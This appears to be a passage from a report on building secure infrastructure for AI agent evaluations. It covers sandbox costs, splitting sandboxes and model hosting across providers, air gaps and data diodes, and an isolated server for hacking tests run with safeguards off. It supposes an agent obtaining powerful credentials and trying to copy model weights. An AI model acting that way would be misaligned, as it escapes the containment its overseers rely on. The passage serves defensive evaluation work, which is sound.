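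At 200 sandboxes per machine, a density between Amazon's and DeepSeek's, 2,000 sandboxes need ten ordinary servers. These cost far less than accelerator servers, so the evaluator can afford to keep them all year, even if they sit idle between tests. It can also wipe and rebuild them on its own schedule.

If a task needs a GPU inside the sandbox, the evaluator can run it on a separate, older server. Eight H100s cost about $14,000 for two weeks at AWS's August price, less than 3% of the cost of the example's main accelerators.

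Renting the two halves from different providers would isolate them further. An agent that obtained powerful credentials on the sandbox side could not use them to copy the weights, because the other provider has its own login and management systems. The link between the halves carries mostly text, so it needs little capacity. But it crosses the internet, and the evaluator must restrict it to traffic between the evaluation program and the model's interface.

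An air gap around only the sandboxes would not work with a rented model, because the model and the sandboxes have to exchange commands and results at every step. A data diode would break this exchange because it lets data through in only one direction. The model and the sandboxes must both be inside the gap.

This is affordable on a small scale. One server with eight B300s can hold a copy of Kimi K3. At the example's ratio of sandboxes to accelerators, it could support about 125 sandboxes at once, or 1,750 day-long runs in two weeks, though limited working memory might reduce that. At NVIDIA's figure for GB200 hardware, eight accelerators cost about $560,000, roughly the price of renting all 128 accelerators for a single evaluation. B300s may well cost more.

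An evaluator could keep such a server for hacking tests run with the safeguards off on models whose weights it has, and run everything else in the cloud. The evaluator would have to carry in software updates as well as packages, and repeat some ordinary tests in both places to check that the closed environment does not change the scores.
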